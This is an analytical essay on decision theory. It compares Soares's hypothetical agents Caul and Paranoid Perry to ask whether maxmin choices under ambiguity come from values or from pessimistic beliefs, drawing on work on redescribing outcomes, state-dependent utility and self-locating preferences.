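Soares didn't discuss a coin of this kind, but his text supports the reading that the toss happens inside every world-part. He let ambiguity determine which world-parts exist and ordinary uncertainty determine the odds within them, and a coin known to be fair falls under ordinary uncertainty. In his Game of Drawers, for example, Caul averages over the fair gambles before it compares the boxes. He also presented Caul as a Bayesian with Percy's preferences. If one toss settled the whole collection, Caul and Percy would disagree as soon as somebody tossed a fair coin.

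This reading makes it oddly easy for Caul to count as an expected utility maximiser. Caul is sure that the entire range of world-parts exists, so the expected value of the whole is just its value. An agent that cared only about its best-off version, or only about the version in the 47% world-part, could count as one in the same way. The claim that Caul maximises expected utility is informative only if there is some limit on what its utility may depend on.

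### Letting utility depend on the action

Soares accepted that the utility Caul gets from a bet depends on the action it takes, and the utility function given earlier for Caul works this way. The proof does not apply to this function, because if 60¢ won through the package is worth more than 60¢ won by choosing bet 1, the value of the package need not be the average of the values of the bets.

The price of this escape is that any ranking of actions can then be represented in the same way. Take any ranking, however strange, and give each action a a number V(a), with higher numbers for the actions ranked higher. Now let the utility of a be V(a) in every state. Whatever the agent's credences,

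Σ p(s) × V(a) = V(a),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent therefore ranks its actions by expected utility. So does an agent that opens drawers in alphabetical order, and one that would rather lose 6¢ than gain 10¢.

Even cyclic preferences can be redescribed as acyclic if one outcome may be split into several. Thoma's survey *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. The cycle disappears if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes.

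Decision theorists noticed this problem long before Caul. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) cites several early complaints. Howard Raiffa wrote in 1968 that the flexibility had a drawback: "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how theorists interpret the outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

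Soares's use of "utility" is open to this complaint. In *Knightian uncertainty* he imagined choosing between two packages whose payments depended on the roll of a thousand-sided die. One had an expected payment $1 higher than the other, but carried a small chance of losing $898. He would decline that one if the figures were dollars but take it at once if they were units of utility, because utility already includes the pain of losing, any later regret and even a taste for equality. On this usage, Caul's concern for its worst-off version is part of its utility, so Caul maximises expected utility. But so does Percy once somebody relabels his payoffs, and so does the agent that opens drawers in alphabetical order.

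### How finely may outcomes be described?

The dispute is therefore about what the description of an outcome may include. Savage's theory has a formal requirement that Caul can't meet. As Thoma explains, Savage assumed that for every outcome there is a constant act, which brings about that outcome in every state. This is a demanding assumption for any agent. If great happiness is an outcome, some act must make the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

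For Caul the requirement is contradictory. One of Caul's outcomes would have to be something like "gaining 16¢ while another version does worse". No action can give this outcome to every version, because then no version would be doing worse. However, many decision theorists regard constant acts as a weakness of Savage's theory, and Richard Jeffrey's rival theory does without them. Jeffrey defined outcomes so that each one entails the act that led to it. So the problem with constant acts alone doesn't rule Caul out as an expected utility maximiser.

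James Joyce's rule, which Thoma also reports, is more accommodating. Joyce holds that an outcome is underdescribed if some further circumstance would make the agent like it more or less. Once an outcome is fully described, its value can't depend on the state or the act. This suggests a way to repair Caul's utility function. With two equally weighted world-parts, an expected gain of 16¢ for the version at 60% has a utility of 32 if bet 2 comes with a gift of 22¢, and zero under bet 1. We can call these outcomes "16¢ as the worst-off version" and "16¢ as the better-off version". Each then has the same utility wherever it occurs, and the utility function no longer mentions actions.

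The repair also removes the arbitrary rule for ties. When Caul holds both bets, each version's outcome is "10¢, as well off as the other", and we can give this a utility of 10 for both versions instead of 20 for one and zero for the other. (In general, we divide the inner payoff of the worst-off versions by their combined weight.)

The two-line proof now fails because the package leads to an outcome that neither bet has. Bet 1 leads to "−6¢ as the worst-off version" and "16¢ as the better-off version", while the package leads to "5¢, as well off as the other". The package therefore no longer counts as a mixture of the bets, so Caul neither breaks independence nor obeys it in any demanding sense.

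Baccelli and Mongin object to defending an axiom in this way, so that it holds only because it has nothing left to apply to. They want the axiom, together with the agent's other preferences, to *require* the puzzling choice. By that standard the repair achieves little. Expected utility theory doesn't let us infer that Caul accepts the package from its refusal of bet 1 and its refusal of bet 2. To infer that, we also need to know that Caul cares about the worst-off version.

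### When a redescription is legitimate

Some redescriptions seem right. Thoma retells a case from the economist Mark Machina in which ninety-nine of a lottery's hundred tickets win a trip to Venice. The holder of the last ticket either watches a film about Venice or sits at home bored. Many people would normally prefer the film but choose boredom here, because the film would remind them of the trip they just missed. This violates the sure-thing principle unless "the film, with disappointment" is a different outcome from "the film". Hardly anyone objects to adding the disappointment to the description of the outcome, since it is a real and unpleasant part of the evening.

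Nothing similar has to happen to Caul's versions. The version in the 60% world-part can expect 16¢ with exactly the same feelings whether or not it is the worst-off, and it may never find out whether it is. The difference lies in its relation to another version.

Baccelli and Mongin compare three rules for deciding when two outcomes are distinct. John Broome, who defends expected utility theory in *Weighing Goods* (1991), distinguishes outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier distinguishes them if the agent actually prefers one to the other, and Philip Pettit if they differ in some property the agent cares about. The outcomes Caul treats as different clearly count as distinct under Dreier's and Pettit's rules. Whether they do under Broome's depends on what "rational" means. If it means only that the agent's choices fit its aims,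 they do. If the aims themselves must be justifiable, we can't say whether Caul maximises expected utility until we know whether it is reasonable to care only about the worst-off version.

Amartya Sen's work supports the more permissive view. He argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest takes the middle-sized of three pieces of cake, but takes the smallest when only those two pieces are on offer. This looks inconsistent until we learn that the guest is too polite ever to take the largest piece available. In another, someone accepts an invitation to tea but stays at home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host.

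A similar explanation is available for Caul, whose behaviour is in one way more orderly than the guest's. The guest's opinion of a piece of cake depends on what else is on the plate, whereas Caul values each action independently of the alternatives, so adding or removing an option never reverses its preference between two others. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, formalised cases like the cake by making the test of rationality conditional on the norm. The norm forbids some options in each menu, and the chooser has to be consistent only over the rest. Baccelli and Mongin credit them with giving the story about politeness a proper theory, but complain that the condition the guest seemed to violate still holds only vacuously.

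They are much more critical of attempts to redescribe the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. A person first chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Choosing the certain 100 million first and the 10% chance of 500 million second violates expected utility, at least if the outcomes are sums of money. People often excuse these choices by saying that getting nothing in the first gamble would bring regret.

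Baccelli and Mongin worked this excuse out in full. In the standard theories of regret, the person compares what the two options would have paid on the same draw. These comparisons are the same in both choices, so regret gives no reason to switch. Disappointment is a better explanation, because the average prize is 139 million in the first gamble and 50 million in the 10% gamble, which makes winning nothing more disappointing in the first. But to measure disappointment, the person has to compare what happens in one state with what would have happened in others, and the resulting theory of choice violates the sure-thing principle.

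Caul's utility function covers every version under every action, so it is more than an ad hoc fix for one awkward number. It also reproduces the choices it is meant to explain. But like a theory of disappointment, it does so by comparing one place with another, and independence fails if we list only the payoffs.

### The best defence of Caul

Caul's outcome descriptions include being the worst-off version, which Caul has a stated reason to care about. Caul believes that the other versions exist, so being worse off than all of them is a fact about a version, much as being the poorest person in a town is a fact about a resident. Caul also states its concern before anyone offers it a bet, and the same concern applies to every action, so "worst-off version" isn't a label that a theorist added afterwards to save an axiom.

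This answers much of the triviality objection. The construction that represents any ranking assigns each action its own number, and those numbers need not be related. Caul's utilities all follow from the inner payoffs and the weights by one rule, which has consequences that an observer could check. Caul never picks an action if another would leave every version better off, and it is indifferent to any gain that leaves the lowest expected payoff unchanged. Turning down both bets together would show that an agent wasn't Caul.

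The defence has two limits. First, these predictions come from the rule about the worst-off version, not from expected utility theory, which would have accommodated the opposite rule equally well. Second, the defence doesn't extend to Percy. Dreier pointed out that someone's choices aren't shown to be rational just because an unusual extra preference would make them so, since the person may not have that preference. Percy thinks there is one coin with one weighting, and he has no other versions of himself to include in the description of his outcomes.

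Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers another way to describe the case. Buchak calls agents "globally sensitive" if they care about features that an action's outcomes have only in combination across states, such as a guarantee of a million dollars. Buchak argues that this can be rational within limits and that the theory of choice should explicitly allow for it, whereas Broome would keep expected utility. An action's lowest expected payoff across world-parts is such a feature. On Buchak's approach, we could leave the inner payoffs unchanged and say that Caul combines them by a rule other than expected utility.

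The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz leans the other way. He would keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function instead, and he notes that Richard Pettigrew has rephrased Buchak's own model this way. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call it "utterly unpractical" to develop models of regret like this, and Schwarz grants that they may be right. For Caul the two approaches predict the same choices, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which description is more useful. Caul is an expected utility maximiser if utility can depend on how a version's prospects compare with those of the others, but not if it can depend only on what the versions receive. Under the broader definition, many agents whose choices are nothing like Caul's are expected utility maximisers too.

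### A near relative that passes

An agent very like Caul maximises expected utility without considering who is worst off. It treats the odds as part of the outcomes, so each version receives a chance of winning, and it values these chances on one fixed scale, as Bradley's agent does. Thoma doubts that redescribing outcomes can easily deal with Ellsberg's paradox, but Baccelli and Mongin find this approach the most promising of those they examine. They use an urn with three numbered balls to separate the colours of the balls from the number drawn, much as Caul separates the world-parts from the odds within them. They connect the approach to second-order expected utility, in which the agent calculates an expectation for each possible urn, passes it through a fixed curve, and averages the results. They qualify their praise because the approach works only by revising the states as well as the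 outcomes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an expected gain of x cents in a world-part has a utility of −e^(−x), so that a loss matters far more than a gain of the same size. With equal weights on the 40% and 60% world-parts, bet 1 and bet 2 are each as good as a sure loss of 5.31¢, while both bets together are worth 10¢. The package with a toss inside every world-part is worth 5¢, more than either bet, and this time independence matters. If one toss settles the whole collection, the package is worth exactly as much as either bet. With the steeper curve −e^(−10x), each bet is as good as a sure loss of 5.93¢, and as the curve gets steeper, the figure approaches Caul's 6¢.

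No fixed utility curve reproduces Caul's preferences exactly, because such a curve gives an improvement for one version the same value whatever the other version expects. If the version in the 40% world-part expects −6¢, Caul doesn't care whether the version in the 60% world-part expects 0¢ or 16¢, because the minimum is −6¢ either way. Caul cares a good deal when the version at 40% expects 10¢, because the same improvement then raises the minimum from 0¢ to 10¢.

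## Can its choices be told apart from those of an agent that expects the worst?

Caul makes the maxmin choices because of its values, while Paranoid Perry, the other agent Soares described, makes them because of its beliefs. Perry is a Bayesian that maximises expected utility, wants money in the ordinary way, and thinks there is only one world. But it is convinced that nature always sets the odds against it after it has acted.

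With Percy's coin, nature may choose any weighting from 40% to 60% heads. If Perry takes only bet 1, which pays on heads, it expects nature to choose 40%, and if it takes only bet 2, it expects 60%. In each case it expects to lose 6¢. The two bets together gain 10¢ whatever nature does, so Perry refuses either bet alone but accepts the pair.

Soares told a similar story about Ellsberg's urn. Perry trusts the draw, perhaps because it built the mechanism, but suspects that a malicious spirit chooses the urn after Perry bets. It expects an urn with no black balls if it bets on black, and one with no yellow balls if it bets on red or yellow. So it prefers 1a to 1b and 2b to 2a, as most people do.

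Perry's credence in heads is an action-dependent probability, 0.4 if it takes bet 1 and 0.6 if it takes bet 2. This is stranger than the ordinary suspicion of a customer who distrusts bookmakers, whose credence changes with what they offer her. If a bookmaker lets her back either tennis player at 2:1, she learns nothing from the offer about which player is weaker, and she can accept. Perry still refuses, because it thinks that whichever player it backs will be the weaker one.

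Another oddity is that Percy's coin has already landed, so Perry has to believe that its choice now is connected with a past weighting. Soares had Perry suggest two explanations to the bookmaker. Nature might be able to alter the past, or the bookmaker might have simulated Perry and made the offer only after finding that Perry would pick the wrong player. The second explanation requires only a very good predictor, and it doesn't change Perry's calculations.

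### The same number by two routes

As before, let E_i(a) be the expected inner payoff of action a at the odds numbered i, and let i*(a) be the odds at which it is lowest. Perry gives probability 1 to i*(a) and probability 0 to all the other odds. It values what it receives at face value, whatever it did to get it. So the expected utility of a is

1 × E_i*(a)(a) + 0 × (everything else) = min over i of E_i(a).

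Caul gives each world-part a fixed weight m(i) and lets the utility vary with the action instead. The sum for Caul also came to min over i of E_i(a). The two agents therefore give the same value to every unmixed action, meaning one that doesn't leave the choice of bet to a randomising device. They would rank any list of these actions identically and pay the same price for each, so we can't tell them apart by their choices among unmixed actions, whatever bets we offer.

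The match holds for each set of odds separately as well as for the totals. This is the calculation for the coin, with only the 40% and 60% weightings and equal weights for Caul:

| Action and odds | Perry: probability × utility | Caul: weight × utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 at 40% heads | 1 × −6 | ½ × −12 | −6 |
| Bet 1 at 60% heads | 0 × 16 | ½ × 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 at 40% heads | 0 × 16 | ½ × 0 | 0 |
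| Bet 2 at 60% heads | 1 × −6 | ½ × −12 | −6 |

When Perry takes bet 1, it thinks an expected gain of 16¢ would be well worth having but that there is no chance it faces one. Caul thinks one of its versions does face that gain, but gives it no value. An agent between these two could give the worst odds a probability of ¾ and value the prospect there at −8. It would get the same product of −6, provided it gave no value to what happened at the other odds.

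One objection to action-dependent utility was that it can represent any ranking of actions. Action-dependent probability is only slightly less permissive. If the utility of money is fixed, changing the probabilities can only move an action's value between its lowest and highest payoffs. Bet 1 could have any value from −50¢ to +60¢, but a sure 10¢ is worth 10¢ whatever the probabilities. So an agent that prefers a sure loss of 6¢ to a sure gain of 10¢ can't be a relative of Perry, although a suitable action-dependent utility function could represent its preference.

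### Why choices fix only the product

The same difficulty arises for much more ordinary agents. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, illustrates it with health insurance. Somebody buys a policy, and we want to know whether she thinks an injury is likely or thinks it unlikely but dreads it. Let u_I be the utility of her situation under the policy if she suffers an injury, and u_H the utility if she stays healthy. If she gives injury a probability of 0.5, the policy is worth

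0.5 × u_I + 0.5 × u_H.

But this equals

p × (0.5/p) × u_I + (1 − p) × (0.5/(1 − p)) × u_H

for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Take p = 0.1. She now thinks injury unlikely, but differences in what she has when injured matter five times as much as before. Her purchases are the same in both cases. In the words of Dreze (2015), in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences*, probabilities and utility scales are not separately identified, because "only their products matter to decisions".

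Savage avoided this by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption picks out one probability assignment, but possibly the wrong one. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), a woman's choices imply a 90% probability that her husband will recover, if money is worth the same to her whether he does or not. Suppose, for illustration, that money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. The same choices then imply odds of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Both interpretations predict her bets, but an employer who needs to know what she believes has to pick the right one. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) adds that even if some state-independent utility function fits her choices, they can't identify her beliefs, because other utility functions fit the choices equally well.

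It may not even be clear what "the same outcome in every state" is. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probability in theorems like Savage's is unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen in state A and 200 yen in state B, and an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in A and one that pays $1 in B. If a dollar is the constant, each state has a probability of one half. If a yen is the constant, the agent is indifferent between 100 yen in A and 200 yen in B, so A is twice as probable as B and has a probability of two thirds.

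Caul and Perry go further than any of these agents, because what varies depends on the action as well as the state. If Caul's utility depended only on the state, the earlier proof about a fair coin that picks the bet would still apply, and Caul couldn't prefer the package to both bets.

Researchers have looked for extra evidence that would separate probability from utility. Mononen's list includes choices made after the agent receives a signal and choices between hypothetical lotteries over states and outcomes. Dreze's own approach, from 1987, uses actions that affect how likely an event is. If the woman buying insurance can also make an injury less likely by taking care, we can infer something about how much she minds being injured from the trouble she is willing to take. Action-dependent probability is useful here because the observer has some independent knowledge of what the action does,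 which the observer lacks in Perry's case.

#### What a maxmin agent reveals

Mononen proves, however, that the impossibility of identifying beliefs and utilities is a "knife-edge case" that comes from the linearity of expected utility, and that maxmin agents often reveal more. Suppose the insurance buyer considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 possible. She then values a policy at the smaller of u_I and u_H, so she buys cover until the two are equal. Her purchase reveals an amount of money when injured and an amount when healthy that have the same utility for her, which no purchase by an expected utility maximiser could do.

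The theorem requires "full-dimensional" uncertainty, which roughly means that the agent is unsure of the relative likelihood of every pair of states. Percy's coin meets this condition, but Ellsberg's urn doesn't because the chance of red is exactly one third under every prior.

But this doesn't help us tell Caul from Perry. If an agent's choices have the maxmin form or one of its generalisations, Mononen's method recovers the set of priors and the utility of money in each state. Caul's and Perry's choices both have the maxmin form, with the same priors and the same inner payoffs, so the method doesn't reveal whether the lowest expected payoff counts because nature will bring it about or because the agent cares about it.

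Without that assumption, even the set of priors is uncertain. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn. A maxmin agent for whom the probability of black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 values a bet on black at 1/6 of the prize. A second agent allows the full range from 0 to 2/3 but follows Hurwicz's rule, giving the worst expected payoff a weight of ¾ and the best a weight of ¼. This agent also values the bet at 1/6 of the prize (¾ × 0 + ¼ × 2/3), and the two agree about every other bet on the urn. The same choices therefore fit either complete pessimism over a narrow range of probabilities or partial pessimism over a wider one.

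Siniscalchi solves this by looking for "plausible priors", which don't depend on the formula. A prior is plausible if, over some group of actions, the agent behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser with that prior and no other. When an action pays at least as much on black as on yellow, both agents behave as if black had a probability of 1/6 and yellow 1/2. When it pays at least as much on yellow as on black, these two probabilities are swapped. The two resulting priors are therefore the plausible ones. For Perry they would be nature's two replies, and for Caul the odds facing the only two versions that ever count.

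So an observer can learn a good deal about which odds the agent's choices respond to, but this doesn't show why the agent responds to them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and Caul and Perry are a very clear example.

### Hidden actions and hostile opponents

Economists have modeled agents like Perry without invoking malicious spirits. In *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors* (Kelsey and Milne, 1999), the decision maker obeys all of Savage's axioms but can also influence the probabilities through actions that an outsider can't see. The decision maker's probabilities may then appear non-additive to the outsider, meaning that the probabilities of an event and its opposite don't sum to 1.

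For example, suppose a bettor can secretly set the coin's chance of heads anywhere from 40% to 60% after buying a ticket. She would pay up to 66¢ for a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, and the same for one that pays $1.10 on tails. An outsider who infers probabilities from these prices gets 0.6 for each side, a total of 1.2. Perry would pay only 44¢ for either ticket, because it thinks somebody else controls the coin. The outsider would then infer 0.4 for each side, a total of 0.8.

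A bettor who controls the coin herself therefore looks like an optimist, and she looks cautious only when another person is involved. Kelsey and Milne add a second individual who can also take a hidden action, and find that this can produce uncertainty aversion over some class of actions even if the second individual helps the decision maker with high probability. So the effect does not require Perry's certainty that nature is hostile. An earlier version, *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Milne and Kelsey, 1994), shows that the preferences produced by the decision maker's own hidden actions are not vulnerable to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

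Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990), in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, start from preferences, as Gilboa and Schmeidler did. In a two-person zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks a row of a table, something beyond its control determines the column, and the cell where they meet gives the payoff. The value of the game is the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee, whatever the column, by choosing a row or a random mixture of rows.

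Hart and colleagues add an axiom about control to most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. If we replace two rows of a payoff table with their average, the agent must be no better off, because its choice now makes less difference. If we replace two columns with their average, it must be no worse off. For example, suppose the rows are "take bet 1" (−6¢ at 40% heads, +16¢ at 60%) and "decline" (0¢ at both). The value of this game is 0¢, because the agent can decline. Averaging the rows leaves −3¢ and +8¢ whatever the agent does, so the value falls to −3¢. Averaging the columns instead makes bet 1 worth 5¢ in both, so the value rises to 5¢. They proved that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it ranks these tables by the value of the game.

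Such an agent behaves as if it had an opponent. Hart and colleagues remark that the result implicitly has the agent believe in this opponent, although their model doesn't represent the opponent explicitly. Caul's case suggests that this is too strong. If a version of Caul sits in each column and tosses its own coin to choose among the rows, Caul ranks the tables in the same way and needn't believe in any opponent. Hart and colleagues use the term "act dependent subjective probability" for a family of theories that includes their own and those with sets of priors, but "act-dependent utility" would describe the same choices.

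Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, also connect games against nature with choice over time. The timing of nature's move matters there, but single choices between unmixed actions leave it undetermined.

### Several selves in one agent

The opponent could also be part of the agent. In Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, the belief that an agent uses to evaluate an action is the outcome of a game between two conflicting forces, which they call Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism moves first and picks a set of priors from a collection of sets, aiming for the highest expected utility. Pessimism then picks the worst prior in that set. The value of an action f is

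W(f) = max over P in the collection of (min over p in P of E_p[u(f)]).

The formula reduces to the maxmin rule when the collection contains only one set, because Optimism then has nothing to choose. If every set contains only one prior, Pessimism has nothing to choose, and the agent evaluates each act by the prior that gives it the highest expected utility.

For Percy's coin, suppose the collection consists of two sets, one with probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.55 and the other from 0.45 to 0.6. Optimism picks the second set for bet 1, Pessimism picks 0.45 from it, and the bet is worth −0.5¢ instead of −6¢. If the sets ran from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6, the bet would be worth 5¢, because Pessimism has less power when the sets overlap less.

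Chandrasekher and colleagues show that this model covers exactly the preferences that satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. It can therefore describe people who dislike ambiguity in unfamiliar matters, such as foreign stocks, but seek it in familiar ones, such as domestic stocks. Neither Caul nor Perry would ever seek ambiguity. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* uses a similar pair of selves, one with worst-case preferences and one with best-case preferences. It examines when an agent that has to choose even where the two disagree ends up with a weighted average like Hurwicz's.

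The selves might also disagree about values instead of probabilities. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, describes a conservative decision maker who knows the probabilities but is unsure how to value the outcomes. This person considers many utility functions and ranks each lottery by its lowest expected utility under any of them. We could think of each function as a self with its own tastes, although Maccheroni describes one unsure person.

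This gives yet another route to Percy's choices, if we let the outcomes include which way the coin fell. Suppose that everyone agrees the coin is fair. One self multiplies the worth of money by 0.8 if the coin lands heads and by 1.2 if it lands tails, and the other self does the reverse. The first self values bet 1 at

0.5 × 0.8 × 60¢ − 0.5 × 1.2 × 50¢ = −6¢,

and the second values it at +16¢. For bet 2 the figures swap, and both selves value the two bets together at 10¢. An agent that always follows its less satisfied self makes all of Percy's choices, with a credence in heads of exactly one half.

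### Evidence that could separate them

The equivalence between Caul and Perry need not hold for mixed actions, so these are an obvious place to look for a difference. If a fair coin picks between bet 1 and bet 2, Perry's response depends on whether nature has to set the odds before this coin lands or can wait to see which bet it picks. Soares's description, in which nature moves after Perry selects a bet, fits both. Perry expects to gain 5¢ if nature has to move first, whatever odds it sets, but to lose 6¢ if nature can wait.

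| Agent | When or where the coin matters | Value of the package |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | nature sets the odds before the toss | +5¢ |
| Perry | nature sets the odds after the toss | −6¢ |
| Caul | a separate toss in every world-part | +5¢ |
| Caul | one toss for the whole collection | −6¢ |

The package therefore separates Caul from Perry only if we already know which kind of each we have. It can still rule out some combinations, and a formal model by Ke and Zhang (2020) makes use of this. Chandrasekher and colleagues describe the model as adding a further minimisation for lotteries over actions, but as equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's for the actions themselves. This gets more complicated if the agent can change its mind after the coin lands. Bade (2016) describes agents that follow through on their best unmixed plans but not on all their best randomised ones, because they don't update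 their preferences when they learn the result of an independent randomisation.

A long record of results would be more informative. Suppose an experimenter makes Perry bet on a thousand coins, 500 on heads and 500 on tails, in a random order. Perry expects to win 40% of the bets on each side, or 400 in all. A version of Caul in the world-part where every coin is weighted to 40% heads expects to win 200 of the bets on heads and 300 on tails, or 500 in all. The version at 60% also expects to win 500, with 300 on heads and 200 on tails.

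If Perry wins 500, it ought to reconsider. That result is more than 700 million times as likely with a 50% chance of winning each bet as with a 40% chance. A Perry that started out 99% sure that nature was hostile would end up almost sure that it wasn't, and would start accepting single bets. But Soares's Perry says that it is *certain*, and no evidence of this kind can move a Bayesian from a probability of 1. No record of wins and losses would refute Caul's values either, because caring about the worst-off version isn't a prediction.

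Adding a payment for the better-off version doesn't distinguish Perry's choices from Caul's. Suppose bet 1 also pays a $1 bonus if the coin turns out to be weighted 60% heads. Perry thinks the bonus will never arrive, and Caul thinks it will go to a version that doesn't count, so neither will pay anything for it. The equivalence guarantees this because the bet with the bonus is another unmixed action. If the bonus does arrive, Perry has seen something it gave no chance of happening, while the version of Caul that receives it has no reason to be surprised.

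A payment offered after nature has moved can distinguish Perry from Caul by their choices alone. Suppose only the 40% and 60% weightings are possible and the agent has already had to take bet 1. The experimenter now offers 1¢ for a promise to pay $1 if the weighting proves to be 60%. Perry believes nature has already chosen 40%, so it expects never to owe the dollar and takes the cent. Caul considers the promise together with bet 1. Accepting would change its expected payoffs from −6¢ at 40% and +16¢ at 60% to −5¢ and −83¢, so Caul refuses. This test works only if Perry thinks nature can't move again and Caul reconsiders which version is worst off when the new offer comes. If Perry thought nature could always revise the odds, it would refuse too.

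Ordinary suspicion of a rigged urn is easier to isolate. An experimenter can fill an urn with 100 balls, each red or black, and let the subject choose the winning colour afterwards. A subject who chooses by tossing a fair coin has an even chance of winning however the urn was filled, because if r of the balls are red, the chance is ½ × r/100 + ½ × (100 − r)/100 = ½. If both urns offer the same $100 prize, this unknown urn is therefore worth at least as much as one known to hold fifty balls of each colour, so a subject whose only worry is rigging has no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

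Perry and the Caul that cares about all the possible urns would still pay extra for the known urn, at least if they name the colour themselves. Whichever colour they name, Perry expects nature to supply an urn without it, and Caul has a version facing such an urn. A persistent preference for the known urn would therefore count against ordinary suspicion but leave Caul and Perry as possible explanations. In Chen's experiment, which kept the ambiguity but removed the difference in information, the subjects instead preferred the ambiguous bet, which neither Caul nor Perry would have done.

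## What does it mean to care about one version of oneself?

Soares wrote that Caul cares only about the version of itself with the worst odds. Two different agents fit this description. One wants the worst-off version to do better, whichever version that is, and would give up its own money to help it. The other cares about itself, doesn't know which version it is, and fears that it may be the unlucky one. The two can refuse exactly the same bets, but only an agent that would make the sacrifice is cautious because of its values, as Soares needed Caul to be.

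### Two gods who don't know which they are

Philosophers often treat a belief as an attitude to a proposition, and one common account treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds. On this account, learning something narrows down which world one might be in. Lewis (1979) argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that this account leaves out an important kind of belief.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit and therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If the god on the tallest mountain found out, he would learn that he has the property of living there. This would be new knowledge about himself, but not a new proposition, because he already knew every true one.

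Someone might object that each god is ignorant of which world he is in, since there is a second possible world exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places. Lewis replied that telling a god he is in the first world wouldn't help, because that world still contains two mountains and, for all he knows, he could live on either.

Desires work in the same way. Suppose that the gods like their world exactly as it is but don't care which god they are. If one of them then wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but the world wouldn't have to be different to satisfy it. His new desire is a self-locating preference, because no impersonal description of the world settles whether he gets what he wants. Lewis contrasted a snob's wish about his own place in the world, to live in a better part of town, with a crusader's wish about what the world is like,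 to live in one without avoidable misery.

Preferences and beliefs of this kind affect what people should do. In an example that Lewis adapted from the philosopher John Perry (unrelated to Soares's Paranoid Perry), an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in a library and has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and has to go down to get out, while the other is on a low floor of the Widener library and has to go up. However much Lingens reads about the two men, he can't choose a direction without some opinion about which of them he is. Lewis thought that decision theory needed only one small change to handle this, which is for the agent to assign its probabilities and utilities to the inhabitants of worlds instead of to whole worlds.

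Some philosophers now think these cases are just instances of a puzzle from Gottlob Frege, in which someone doesn't realise that the morning star and the evening star are the same object. Torre and Weber disagree in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, because objective information is enough to clear up confusion about the star but not about who one is. The distinction between Caul's two readings requires only that an agent can know everything about the collection of versions and still wonder which one it is.

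### Two agents in one description

In the coin example, one world-part has 40% heads and the other has 60%. A Caul with a whole-collection preference ranks actions by how the worst-off version fares, and its ranking would be the same whichever version it turned out to be. The same is true of the gods' rankings before either god wants a mountain for himself. A self-locating Caul wants money for *itself* and doesn't know which of the two world-parts it is in.

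Self-locating preferences alone don't make Caul cautious. If it values its own money in the ordinary way and gives a credence of one half to each location, bet 1 is worth 5¢ to it and it accepts. It might refuse if it had a set of priors about its own location and applied the maxmin rule to them, but then it would be Percy, with ambiguity about his location instead of the coin. It might also refuse if it were convinced that it would turn out to be the unlucky version whatever it did, but then it would be a kind of Perry. The other versions don't explain its caution in either case. To be a Bayesian who is cautious because of its values, Caul must have the whole-collection preference.

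The difference appears when a version learns where it is. Suppose one version finds proof that it is in the 60% world-part, and the bookmaker asks it whether *both* versions should take bet 1.

| Agent | Bet 1, before learning anything | Bet 1 for both versions, after learning it is at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-collection preference | −6¢, refuses | −6¢, refuses |
| Self-locating, maxmin rule applied to its location | −6¢, refuses | +16¢, accepts |
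| Self-locating, credence ½ in each location | +5¢, accepts | +16¢, accepts |

The whole-collection Caul already knew that there was a version at 60%. When it discovers that it *is* that version, it learns nothing new about how the collection will fare, so it turns down 16¢ to spare the other version a loss of 6¢. The self-locating Caul now knows whose money is at stake and takes the bet. Its counterpart at 40%, on learning its own location, would want both of them to take bet 2 instead, though the two versions agreed about everything before they learned their locations.

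The contrast is this sharp only if the bookmaker's question covers both versions. If the answer affected only the version at 60%, and the other had no bet, the whole-collection Caul would be indifferent, since raising one version from 0¢ to 16¢ leaves the minimum at 0¢. The self-locating Caul would still be keen to accept. How each should act over a series of such discoveries is a question about dynamic consistency.

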